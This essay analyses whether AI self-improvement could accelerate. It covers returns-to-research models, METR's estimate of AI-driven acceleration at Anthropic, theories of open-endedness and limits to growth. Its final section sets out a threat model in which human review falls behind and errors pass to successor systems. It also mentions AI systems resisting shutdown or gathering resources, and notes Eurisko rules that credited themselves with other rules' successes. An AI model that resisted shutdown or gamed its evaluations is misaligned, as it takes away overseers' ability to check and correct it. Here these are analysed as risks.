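Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much a company's AI systems can do with a fixed set of chips. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. In suitable units, the simplest model says

A = E<sup>r</sup>

The exponent r, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency A doubles when total effort E doubles. With r = 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient. With r = 0.5, the total effort has to grow fourfold to double efficiency.

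To double A, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much work as the one before. While people do the research, the pace of work depends on how many of them the company employs. Once AI does it, twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and the work gets done twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

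2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the model gives these times:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | About 511 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | Just under 20 months |

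With r = 0.5, the improvements never stop, but they become barely noticeable after a few rounds. With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 20.5 months, at which point the model's efficiency becomes infinite.

No real system could do this, and the model produces it only because it assumes that r stays above 1 forever, that a more efficient system goes to work immediately, that research needs nothing except AI effort, and that software efficiency has no maximum. With r = 2, the 21st doubling would take about four hours, too little time to train and test a new system. If no doubling could take less than a month, efficiency would double every month from the seventh doubling onwards, which is extremely fast but would never make it infinite.

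In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call growth exponential when its percentage rate stays constant, and hyperbolic when that rate rises as the quantity grows. They consider sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

### Estimates of r

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues compared progress in several American industries with the research effort behind it. They found that effort had risen greatly while progress had stayed steady or slowed. For instance, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

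This rise in research effort doesn't rule out r above 1. The number of transistors doubled roughly 20 times over that period, while research effort doubled a little more than four times, so r for chip density was close to 5. Each doubling took only about 15% more work than the last. Progress in chips didn't become self-accelerating, because a denser chip doesn't design the next one. It is still an open question what happens when AI can do some of the research that improves it.

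*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r for AI software from past growth in efficiency and research effort. When both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. By one estimate, the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality falls to a third each year, so efficiency triples. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has also roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1, the borderline between slowing down and speeding up.

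Other studies they cite give different rates for efficiency. The table keeps their assumption about effort and shows how much difference this makes:

| Efficiency grows each year by a factor of | r | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (training small models) | 0.37 | 3.3 times as long |
| 2.5 (training the largest models) | 0.83 | 15% longer |
| 3 | 1 | The same |
| 3.5 (training and later stages) | 1.14 | 8% shorter |
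| 10 (a higher estimate for all stages) | 2.1 | 30% shorter |

In a 2025 model, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. The loop could fade out or accelerate sharply within that range.

The figures for research effort are no more certain. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, but outsiders don't know how these companies divide their spending between researchers and computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before but efficiency isn't, r has fallen.

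### Whether AI researchers can replace computing power

A company needs chips both to run the AI systems that propose ideas and to test those ideas. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for the final training of models and most of the rest for experiments. If software improvements suddenly gave the company 100 times as many AI researchers, they would have to share the same chips for experiments.

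How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for having fewer experiments. Suppose research needs equal amounts of thinking and experimenting, and the thinking increases 100-fold:

- If thinking can fully replace experiments, total research effort rises about 50-fold.
- If it can partly replace them, in the way economists often assume, effort rises 10-fold.
- If every idea needs an experiment of a fixed size, effort doesn't rise at all.

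More thinking could help AI researchers choose better experiments, test ideas on smaller models, or learn more from old results. But the benefits of some improvements appear only in a large model, and no amount of reasoning on a small one would reveal them.

To include this limit in the simple model, let s be the number of times research effort doubles when software efficiency doubles. In the original version, s was 1. Each doubling of efficiency now takes 2<sup>1/r − s</sup> times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r × s is greater than 1. In the middle case above, s is 0.5, so r would have to be above 2.

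Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried in 2025 to measure how easily more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. They used changes in the relative price of labour and computing power, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test that would randomly give some research teams more people and others more chips, then compare their progress. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI researchers in place of people or surveying managers as cheaper options.

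A separate problem is that better algorithms may add little without more computing power for training. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much past progress in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula that multiplies training computing power, T, by either T or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller, to get a model's capability. If T is 10, raising the quality of the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

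The obstacle may be smaller than this history suggests. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that worked well at larger scales. If their supply of chips were fixed, they might look for different algorithms.

### Software, chip design and chip production

Forethought distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI:

- **Software:** AI finds better algorithms and training methods for chips that already exist.
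- **Chip design:** AI designs chips that do more work, and existing factories make them.
- **Chip production:** AI and robots help build more factories, equipment and power plants, which produce more chips.

The software loop is the fastest, and most estimates of r concern it. The chip design loop has to wait for manufacturing, and the chip production loop has to wait for construction. Discoveries in materials and physics, such as better ways to cool chips, matter mainly for these slower loops.

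Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, better hardware has multiplied the computing power available per dollar by about 1.5, spending has grown 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have made each calculation about three times as useful. Effective computing power has therefore grown roughly 11-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, more and better chips account for about 55% of that growth and algorithms for about 45%. If the number and quality of chips stopped increasing, software would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast to keep up the overall pace.

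The loops are connected because a better model brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues find that several loops can sustain an acceleration together even if none could do so alone, because their strengths add up. With invented numbers, a software loop with a strength of 0.6 and an economic loop with a strength of 0.5 would total 1.1, just above the threshold of 1. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower, so a high combined strength needn't produce a sudden change.

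### How strong the loop is today

To test whether the software loop now sustains itself, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those points would have to roughly double research effort for the next doubling to come as quickly, which is about 15% more effort per point.

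The estimate of the actual figure is based on data from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

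At that strength, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, but the next doubling would take twice the work and so about 1.35 times as long. If the company added no people or chips and one doubling took 6 months, the next would take about 8 months and the one after that about 11. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the benefit of each additional point to grow, so today's average doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

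The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of less than 2. Much of that difference could come from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers today. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If those values replace Anthropic's fourfold figure in the calculation above, the loop would have to be about 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger.

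Naam also points to OpenAI's records of its own research. Without human help, the company's models succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. Naam estimates that on standard coding benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around four hours, about 16 times as long.

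These records are good evidence that AI cannot yet run a research programme alone. They are weaker evidence about speed, because a system that needs help every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of a day. They also come from one company and cover a different mix of tasks than the benchmarks do.

### Below and above the threshold

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. Suppose the number of researchers and chips keeps growing, and AI adds to their work. Without feedback, software efficiency grows at some steady rate. With feedback, the simple model eventually settles at

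1 / (1 − r × s)

times that rate, as long as r × s is below 1. The 9% estimate makes r × s about 0.56, so progress would be about 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help. It wouldn't keep accelerating, and it would slow down if the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the threshold with a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

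reproduction number = a × χ / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how much harder further progress has become. If a is 0.3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 0.1, the reproduction number is 1.5, and a small gain leads to larger ones in later rounds. If reviewers can approve only a fifth of the benefit, χ falls to 0.2 and the reproduction number to 0.6, so the effects die away.

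Even when the reproduction number is above 1, the time it takes to build each new system limits how fast capability can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and half a year between systems, an extra gain in capability takes at least about 10 months to double, however much computing power the company buys. More computing power can speed up ordinary research without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. A loop with a reproduction number just above 1 also looks like ordinary growth at first, so slow progress doesn't rule out a self-sustaining loop.

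Companies also learn from one another. Suppose three companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 internally and gain 0.3 from each of the other two. The combined number is 1.2, so improvements would build on one another across the industry even though no company could sustain this alone. Measurements from a single company would not show this effect.

Burtsev's simulations produce very different timelines depending on a. In the weakest case, feedback never crosses the threshold but still brings artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most tasks, forward by about 2.7 years. In the strongest, the time between AGI and superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. These dates aren't forecasts, because Burtsev didn't estimate the key values from data. The simulations mainly show how much the timing depends on those values, which nobody has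 measured.

### Anthropic's faster progress

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2x and said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's indicators. After reviewing both versions, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

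METR published its own findings on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work.

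In the main measurement, which used Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. To explain this lower result, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less specialized for benchmarks than its competitors'.

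METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI has already sped up development at one leading company. This weakens Naam's September argument that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, although he didn't have the data on unreleased models that METR used.

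But the simple model also gives roughly a doubled pace for a loop below the threshold. The pace would have to keep rising without faster growth in staff and chips to show that the loop sustains itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz lists recent estimates: at least 1.5 in the report on Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the one on Haiku 5.5, and now about 1.9 from METR. He says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. However, METR's figure is higher than the Haiku estimate because it includes newer, unreleased models. The three numbers partly reflect better data about the same period, so they are a poor basis for a trend.

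Employees report a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a 12-fold gain over 16 ECI points would be roughly enough for the loop to sustain itself.

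The polls can't support that conclusion. The newest model's score isn't public. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. The larger figure also fits poorly with METR's finding that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast.

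METR gives several reasons its estimate could be wrong, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in AI as a whole, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the review and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

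Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but says that explaining the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement for one of the most important measurements in the field.

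Some of the missing information should be less sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If companies published these figures every year, it would be much easier to tell a one-time jump from a loop that is getting stronger. Cunningham and Whitfill both work at METR, so their paper and the Anthropic assessment aren't entirely independent.

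### Whether faster AI research would speed up other sciences

AI research might speed up without the rest of science speeding up too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with most other valuable work. Their software loop requires only narrow capabilities, so it could produce rapid progress in programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check, and much less in fields where they aren't.

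Even within AI development, quick, inexpensive checking may produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI could quickly improve the parts of training that a computer can score, but parts that are slow and expensive to test would then limit progress, much as laboratory work limits research when only the thinking gets faster.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving major problems in a few years by combining persistence with great ability. The same post describes an opposing analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Patel may be right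 about AI research that a computer can score quickly, but his comparison is less convincing for ideas that take a large training run to test, because a failed model costs far more than a failed proof.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026) raises a further objection that applies even if AI research becomes fully automatic. It argues that a system can become good at solving problems only if it has a source of them, and that the only source of problems that build general ability is slow, expensive work in the real world. Success in mathematics and games shows that the second claim is too strong for subjects where a computer can generate useful problems. In medicine or materials science, though, a faster AI researcher would still have to test its ideas on patients or samples to learn which were wrong.

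## Whether the improvement could go on without limit

The speed of a process doesn't determine whether it has a limit. A system that doubles its score every month on a 100-question test improves faster and faster, but it can't score above 100. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in finite natural systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, which speeds up at first and then flattens. Growth can also keep slowing down without ever reaching a limit. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on a scale with no maximum, the second adds 5, the third adds about 3.3, and round n adds 10/n. The total eventually passes any number, but it takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass 100 and about 272 million to pass 200.

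The supply of discoveries and the system's ability could also have different limits. A program that lists every consequence of some axioms never runs out of theorems, but it never gets better at finding them. The strongest form of the claim requires both to keep growing.

### What "open-ended" means

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the most precise definition of open-endedness. (Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author, later co-founded Recursive.) In this definition, a system produces a series of outputs, such as designs or proofs, and an observer studies the outputs so far and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable.

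Let e(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later output T′ with

e(t, T′) > e(t, T)

So an observer who stops studying will keep meeting outputs that are harder to predict. The system is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

e(t′, T) < e(t, T)

This means that seeing more of the outputs always makes the later ones easier to predict.

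A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because an observer who has learned that every pattern is equally likely has nothing left to learn. If the television keeps switching between unrelated channels, each new channel may be a surprise, but the earlier ones don't help the observer predict the next one, so it fails the learnability condition.

Whether the improvement counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. An engineer could learn from a system that designs new aircraft, but a mouse could not, and a far more intelligent alien might find nothing new in the designs. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if its output stays both novel and learnable to the observer only up to some point in time.

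The definition sets no minimum size for the surprises. The error could rise from 5 to 7.5, then to 8.75 and so on, without ever reaching 10, and the system would still count as novel.

Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to AlphaGo, AlphaZero and similar programs that learn by playing themselves. The outputs are the successive versions of the player. Experts found AlphaGo's moves surprising and played better after studying them, so the program was open-ended for them. But because perfect play exists in chess, AlphaZero can be open-ended only for a time.

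A system that proves theorems has no such limit on its outputs, but it can still fail either condition. Multiplying ever longer numbers would teach nothing new to a reader who can already multiply. If every proof depends on an unrelated trick, the earlier proofs won't help anyone understand the later ones. To be open-ended for mathematicians, the system would have to keep proving unfamiliar theorems whose ideas help them understand the next ones. Its work could also remain open-ended for another AI system long after people could no longer follow it.

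### Why discoveries might never run out

Mathematics offers the strongest case for improvement without limit. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for basic arithmetic, and listable by a computer, then there are statements about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. Mathematicians can add one of these statements as a new axiom, but the larger set still leaves others unsettled.

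Discoveries also make new questions possible. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) gives the example of negative numbers, which gave meaning to previously impossible calculations such as 3 − 5. The concept of entropy likewise let physicists describe regularities they had no good way to express before.

Evolution and human science have also kept producing novelty for a very long time, although that can't show that it never ends.

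Artificial systems have leveled off much sooner. AdA, a Google DeepMind agent, learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. According to Hughes and colleagues, its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training because the tasks were not varied enough and the network was too small. Another system, POET, evolved obstacle courses together with the agents that had to cross them. Moving agents from one course to another let them master courses they could not learn through direct training. POET would eventually level off too, once its agents could cross every kind of terrain the software can describe.

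Hughes and colleagues expect that language models could remove this limit, because they can invent tasks in almost any subject and have learned much of what people find interesting. This is plausible, but their paper was a position paper and didn't test such a system over a long period.

### Concepts and scoring rules that people supplied

Cao and Yang argue that current AI systems search within a framework that people have set up. They describe two gaps between these systems and open-ended ones. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new concepts, rather than only combining existing ones, and keeping them for later use. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping when much of its value may appear only later.

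One proposal is that a useful new concept should shorten the solutions to a whole family of problems by more, in total, than the length of its own definition. Suppose 50 programs contain the same 20 lines of code, 1,000 lines in total. A programmer who defines those lines once and then uses a one-line command in each program needs only 70 lines. For a single program, the same approach would take 21 lines instead of 20.

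The concept should also make it possible to solve some problems for the first time. Suppose a solution takes 12 steps with 10 choices at each, so a search may have to try a trillion combinations. If a new concept adds an eleventh choice at each step but cuts the solution to six steps, the search has fewer than 1.8 million combinations to try.

The two conditions don't quite fit together as Cao and Yang write them. They treat an out-of-reach problem as having an infinitely long solution, so a concept that brings every problem in the family within reach saves an infinite amount, however long its definition is. It would make more sense to measure the saving only on problems that were already solvable. Cao and Yang acknowledge that their definitions need more work.

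Cao and Yang then sort AI systems into four levels. An ordinary chatbot answers within a fixed framework. AlphaEvolve also works within a fixed framework, but it improves its answers using scores from an evaluator that people supplied. DreamCoder, an older program-writing system, goes further by turning recurring pieces of code into new commands, which it uses on later problems, but people chose its problems and its scoring rule. Cao and Yang put no existing system at the top level, where a system would invent lasting concepts in many fields and revise its own standards for judging them.

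They wrote in July 2026, and the vocabulary gap may have narrowed since then if OpenAI's November matrix proof contains the new framework that Ryan Williams sees in it. One could also reply that a mathematical definition is an abbreviation, so anything a mathematician can prove with it also has a longer proof without it. A system that never defined anything could in principle reach the same theorems, but in practice the proofs would be too long. If each of 40 definitions uses the previous one twice, writing out the last in full takes about a trillion copies of the first.

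Cao and Yang also cite a proof by Avestimehr and colleagues that a system can't discover anything outside its original range if retraining never extends that range. This limits language models less than it seems to, because they give almost any sequence of words some probability. However, the probability they give the right idea may be one in a trillion.

The verifier gap is harder to dismiss. Sometimes, as with a new drug, the standard is clear and the test is only slow. But no test available when entropy was introduced could have measured its full value, because much of that value came from theories and machines people later developed using the concept. Similarly, outside researchers had to point out the value of the circuit result in OpenAI's November proof.

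Individual people don't meet the highest standard either. A scientist inherits most concepts from others, and a whole field may take decades to decide which new ones to keep. Cao and Yang suggest that AI may similarly need many systems that explore different ideas and keep some that look useless for now.

### Processes with no shortcut

Some calculations have shortcuts. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, a computer can do almost a million additions, or it can multiply 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halve the result. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes have no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. He calls this computational irreducibility.

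His best-known example is rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. At each step, a cell looks at itself and its two neighbours. If its left neighbour is white, it becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If its left neighbour is black, it becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. The first five rows, starting from one black cell, are:

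```
□□□□■□□□□
□□□■■■□□□
□□■■□□■□□
□■■□■■■■□
■■□□■□□□■
```

The left edge soon settles into a regular pattern, but the middle looks random. If Wolfram is right, no AI system, however intelligent, can find the colour of the middle cell after a billion steps without doing essentially all the computation for those steps.

Stephen Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* tests how well a neural network can predict a cellular automaton. A network with about 800,000 weights, trained on 32 million examples, predicted the simple parts of the pattern correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right. The network was tiny by current standards, and one failure can't show that no shortcut exists for predicting the pattern. Wolfram bases the more general claim that such shortcuts don't exist on a principle he proposed himself, which says that complicated natural processes are as sophisticated as the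 computers used to predict them.

Irreducibility would prevent an AI from knowing everything, but the AI could still keep learning. Wolfram argues that every irreducible process has infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", regularities that somebody can find and use, and concludes that there will always be more to discover. He also expected irreducibility to make it hard for AI to help much at the frontiers of mathematics, but the proofs of 2026 suggest that those frontiers contain more usable regularities than he thought.

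The more practical effect is to slow self-improvement, because even a superintelligence might have to train a model to find out whether its new training method works.

### Limits from physics and mathematics

Physics limits what any machine can do. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Today's chips use far more, so they have a lot of room to improve. Genewein and colleagues also list a limit on how much information fits into a finite space with finite energy. A machine of fixed size therefore has a finite number of possible states, so it can't keep improving forever unless it grows.

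A self-improving machine can't grow arbitrarily fast, because nothing travels faster than light. If a machine with a volume of one cubic metre doubled in volume every year, after about 184 years it would have to fill more space than light could have reached since it started. Its growth therefore can't stay exponential forever, although it could continue more slowly. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, the amount of matter the machine could reach is also finite.

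Mathematics sets other limits. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever finish running. An AI system therefore has no general method for predicting what a rewritten version of itself will do. It can still test particular versions, or prove facts about some of them.

AI may also discover limits that apply to AI, or show that supposed limits don't exist. If OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication is correct, no future system, however intelligent, can find a method with a smaller exponent. Genewein and colleagues mention a proposed proof, written with Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which would restrict how much faster quantum computers can be on problems without special structure. They also mention attempts by AI systems to refute the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows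 exponentially with the number of variables. If one of these refutations holds up, a limit that many computer scientists believe in does not exist.

Most of these limits leave a lot of room for improvement. Limits on computing time usually apply to the hardest cases, and approximate methods often do well on the cases people care about. Genewein and colleagues also admit that the limits are little help in predicting whether AI could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing.

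One proposed measure of intelligence has a maximum score. It averages a system's performance across every task that a computer could set, with simpler tasks counting for more. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the maximum score, but no computer can run it. Real systems could keep improving forever, getting closer to AIXI's score without ever reaching it.

### How a system could choose its own problems

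An endless supply of true results might not be useful. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. In chemistry, interest runs out quickly enough that nobody has had reason to list even some simple molecules. Wolfram reports that at least 42 of the 159 possible alkanes (a simple type of hydrocarbon) with 11 carbon atoms are missing from the chemical registries he checked.

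Verifiers don't solve this problem. Chen and colleagues distinguish between checking a result and deciding what is worth checking, and they find that a stronger verifier helps only with the checking. A system that chooses its own problems also needs a way to invent candidates and a score for deciding which to pursue.

The idea goes back to the 1970s, when Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician searched for interesting concepts by changing small programs. Lenat later acknowledged that much of its success came from the programming language, in which random changes often produced meaningful mathematics. His next system, Eurisko, could revise its own rules for judging what was interesting. Some of the rules began recording themselves as the source of other rules' successes.

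Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a system for learning to describe its experience more briefly. If a new idea cuts the record of everything the system has seen from 1,000 pages to 950, the system earns 50 points. It earns nothing for random static, which no idea can shorten, or for familiar material, which it has already shortened. This steers the system towards what it can learn next, but Cao and Yang object that the reward can't measure a concept's value for problems that nobody can state yet.

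Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, had a system learn how to score interestingness. They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program creates definitions and conjectures using 13 rules, and an automatic prover tries to settle the conjectures. One rule turns "x times z equals y" into "x divides y" by requiring that some such z exists. Counting a number's divisors and requiring exactly two would give the prime numbers.

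A language model wrote short programs that score how interesting each concept is, and FERMAT used the scores to decide what to develop next. The scoring programs that led to the most concepts on a list of well-known ones became the basis for new versions. The resulting programs did much better than hand-written scoring rules in both elementary number theory and the study of finite number systems. But people had supplied FERMAT's rules and the list, and a program that is good at rediscovering prime numbers may not give a high score to an important concept that is missing from the list.

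Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared such scores with what mathematicians choose to highlight. He looked at which theorems in the Lean library Mathlib its contributors describe as main results, which appear on four well-known lists, and which have names. Each score then had to rank a highlighted theorem above another theorem from the same field. The percentages show how often it did, where guessing would give 50%:

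| Basis of the score | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the proof relative to the statement | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| A language model that reads only the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| All the measured features of the theorem and its proof | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| The features and the language model together | 81% | 87% | 84% |

Highlighted theorems tend to have short statements and long proofs that draw on several fields. Knowing how often later proofs used a theorem hardly improved the predictions, so a system could estimate how interesting a theorem is as soon as the theorem is proved. The three ways of highlighting theorems reflected much the same preferences. Gangloff's results show that people's choices are at least fairly predictable, even if Wolfram is right that nothing is interesting until people choose to make it so. The language models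 Gangloff used date from 2024, so newer ones may predict those choices better.

These scores would still be a poor filter for machine-made mathematics. If a system proves 10,000 theorems and 10 are worth reading, a score that ranks pairs correctly 83% of the time would place about 1,700 of the others above a typical good one. The real task is probably harder, because somebody had already judged everything in Mathlib worth including. A score learned from past choices may also undervalue a result that starts a new field.

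A discovery loop could avoid some of this by scoring results on whether they help solve other problems. That would work well for a lemma or a training method, whose effects appear quickly, but much less well for a concept like entropy. The system would also still need some way to decide which other problems matter.

### No known ceiling and no ceiling at all

"Unbounded" improvement can mean that nobody knows of a limit, or that there is none. Experiments can support only the first claim, because a system that has improved for 1,000 rounds may stop at the next one. The second claim needs a proof. Mathematicians have proved that the supply of theorems is unlimited, but nobody has proved the same about an AI system's ability, and physics suggests that the ability of a machine made from a finite amount of matter is limited.

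The evidence from AI concerns only known limits, and it varies by field. AdA levelled off after about a month, and R-Zero made most of its gains in the first of three rounds. In research mathematics, AI systems were still producing major new results in November 2026, and nobody has found a limit there.

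## Inherited errors, gamed tests and the loss of human review

The discovery loop could become dangerous long before it reached a limit. People might lose track of what the loop was producing, and then lose the ability to correct it. The argument for this has four steps:

1. AI systems produce results, including changes to AI itself, faster than people can check them.
2. Later systems learn from the unchecked results or rely on them.
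3. Mistakes and unwanted aims pass from each system to its successors.
4. Dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards that would contain them.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such a system wouldn't have to be conscious or hostile to do great harm. It might gather resources or resist a shutdown only because doing so helps it achieve a badly specified goal. They distinguish three outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The last doesn't require a disaster, because people could gradually hand over decisions until they could no longer take them back.

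### Evidence for each step

Checking already seems to be falling behind. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. An engineer who used to spend two minutes reviewing each change would have to review eight times as many in the same total time, leaving 15 seconds for each, unless AI took over some of the reviewing. Individual results may also get longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* projects that if the trend holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

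Anthropic later postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number doesn't show how serious the issues were or whether AI caused them, but it suggests a large backlog.

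People don't have to check every result to find common faults. If one result in ten has a fault that a reviewer would recognize, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one faulty result. If the fault affects one result in 1,000, the chance is only about 5%. A small sample will therefore usually miss a rare fault, even if many later results depend on it.

There is also evidence that the second step happens, though not yet on a dangerous scale. Researchers trained later protein models on AlphaFold's untested predictions, and one of OpenAI's October manuscripts relies on two other papers that no referee had approved.

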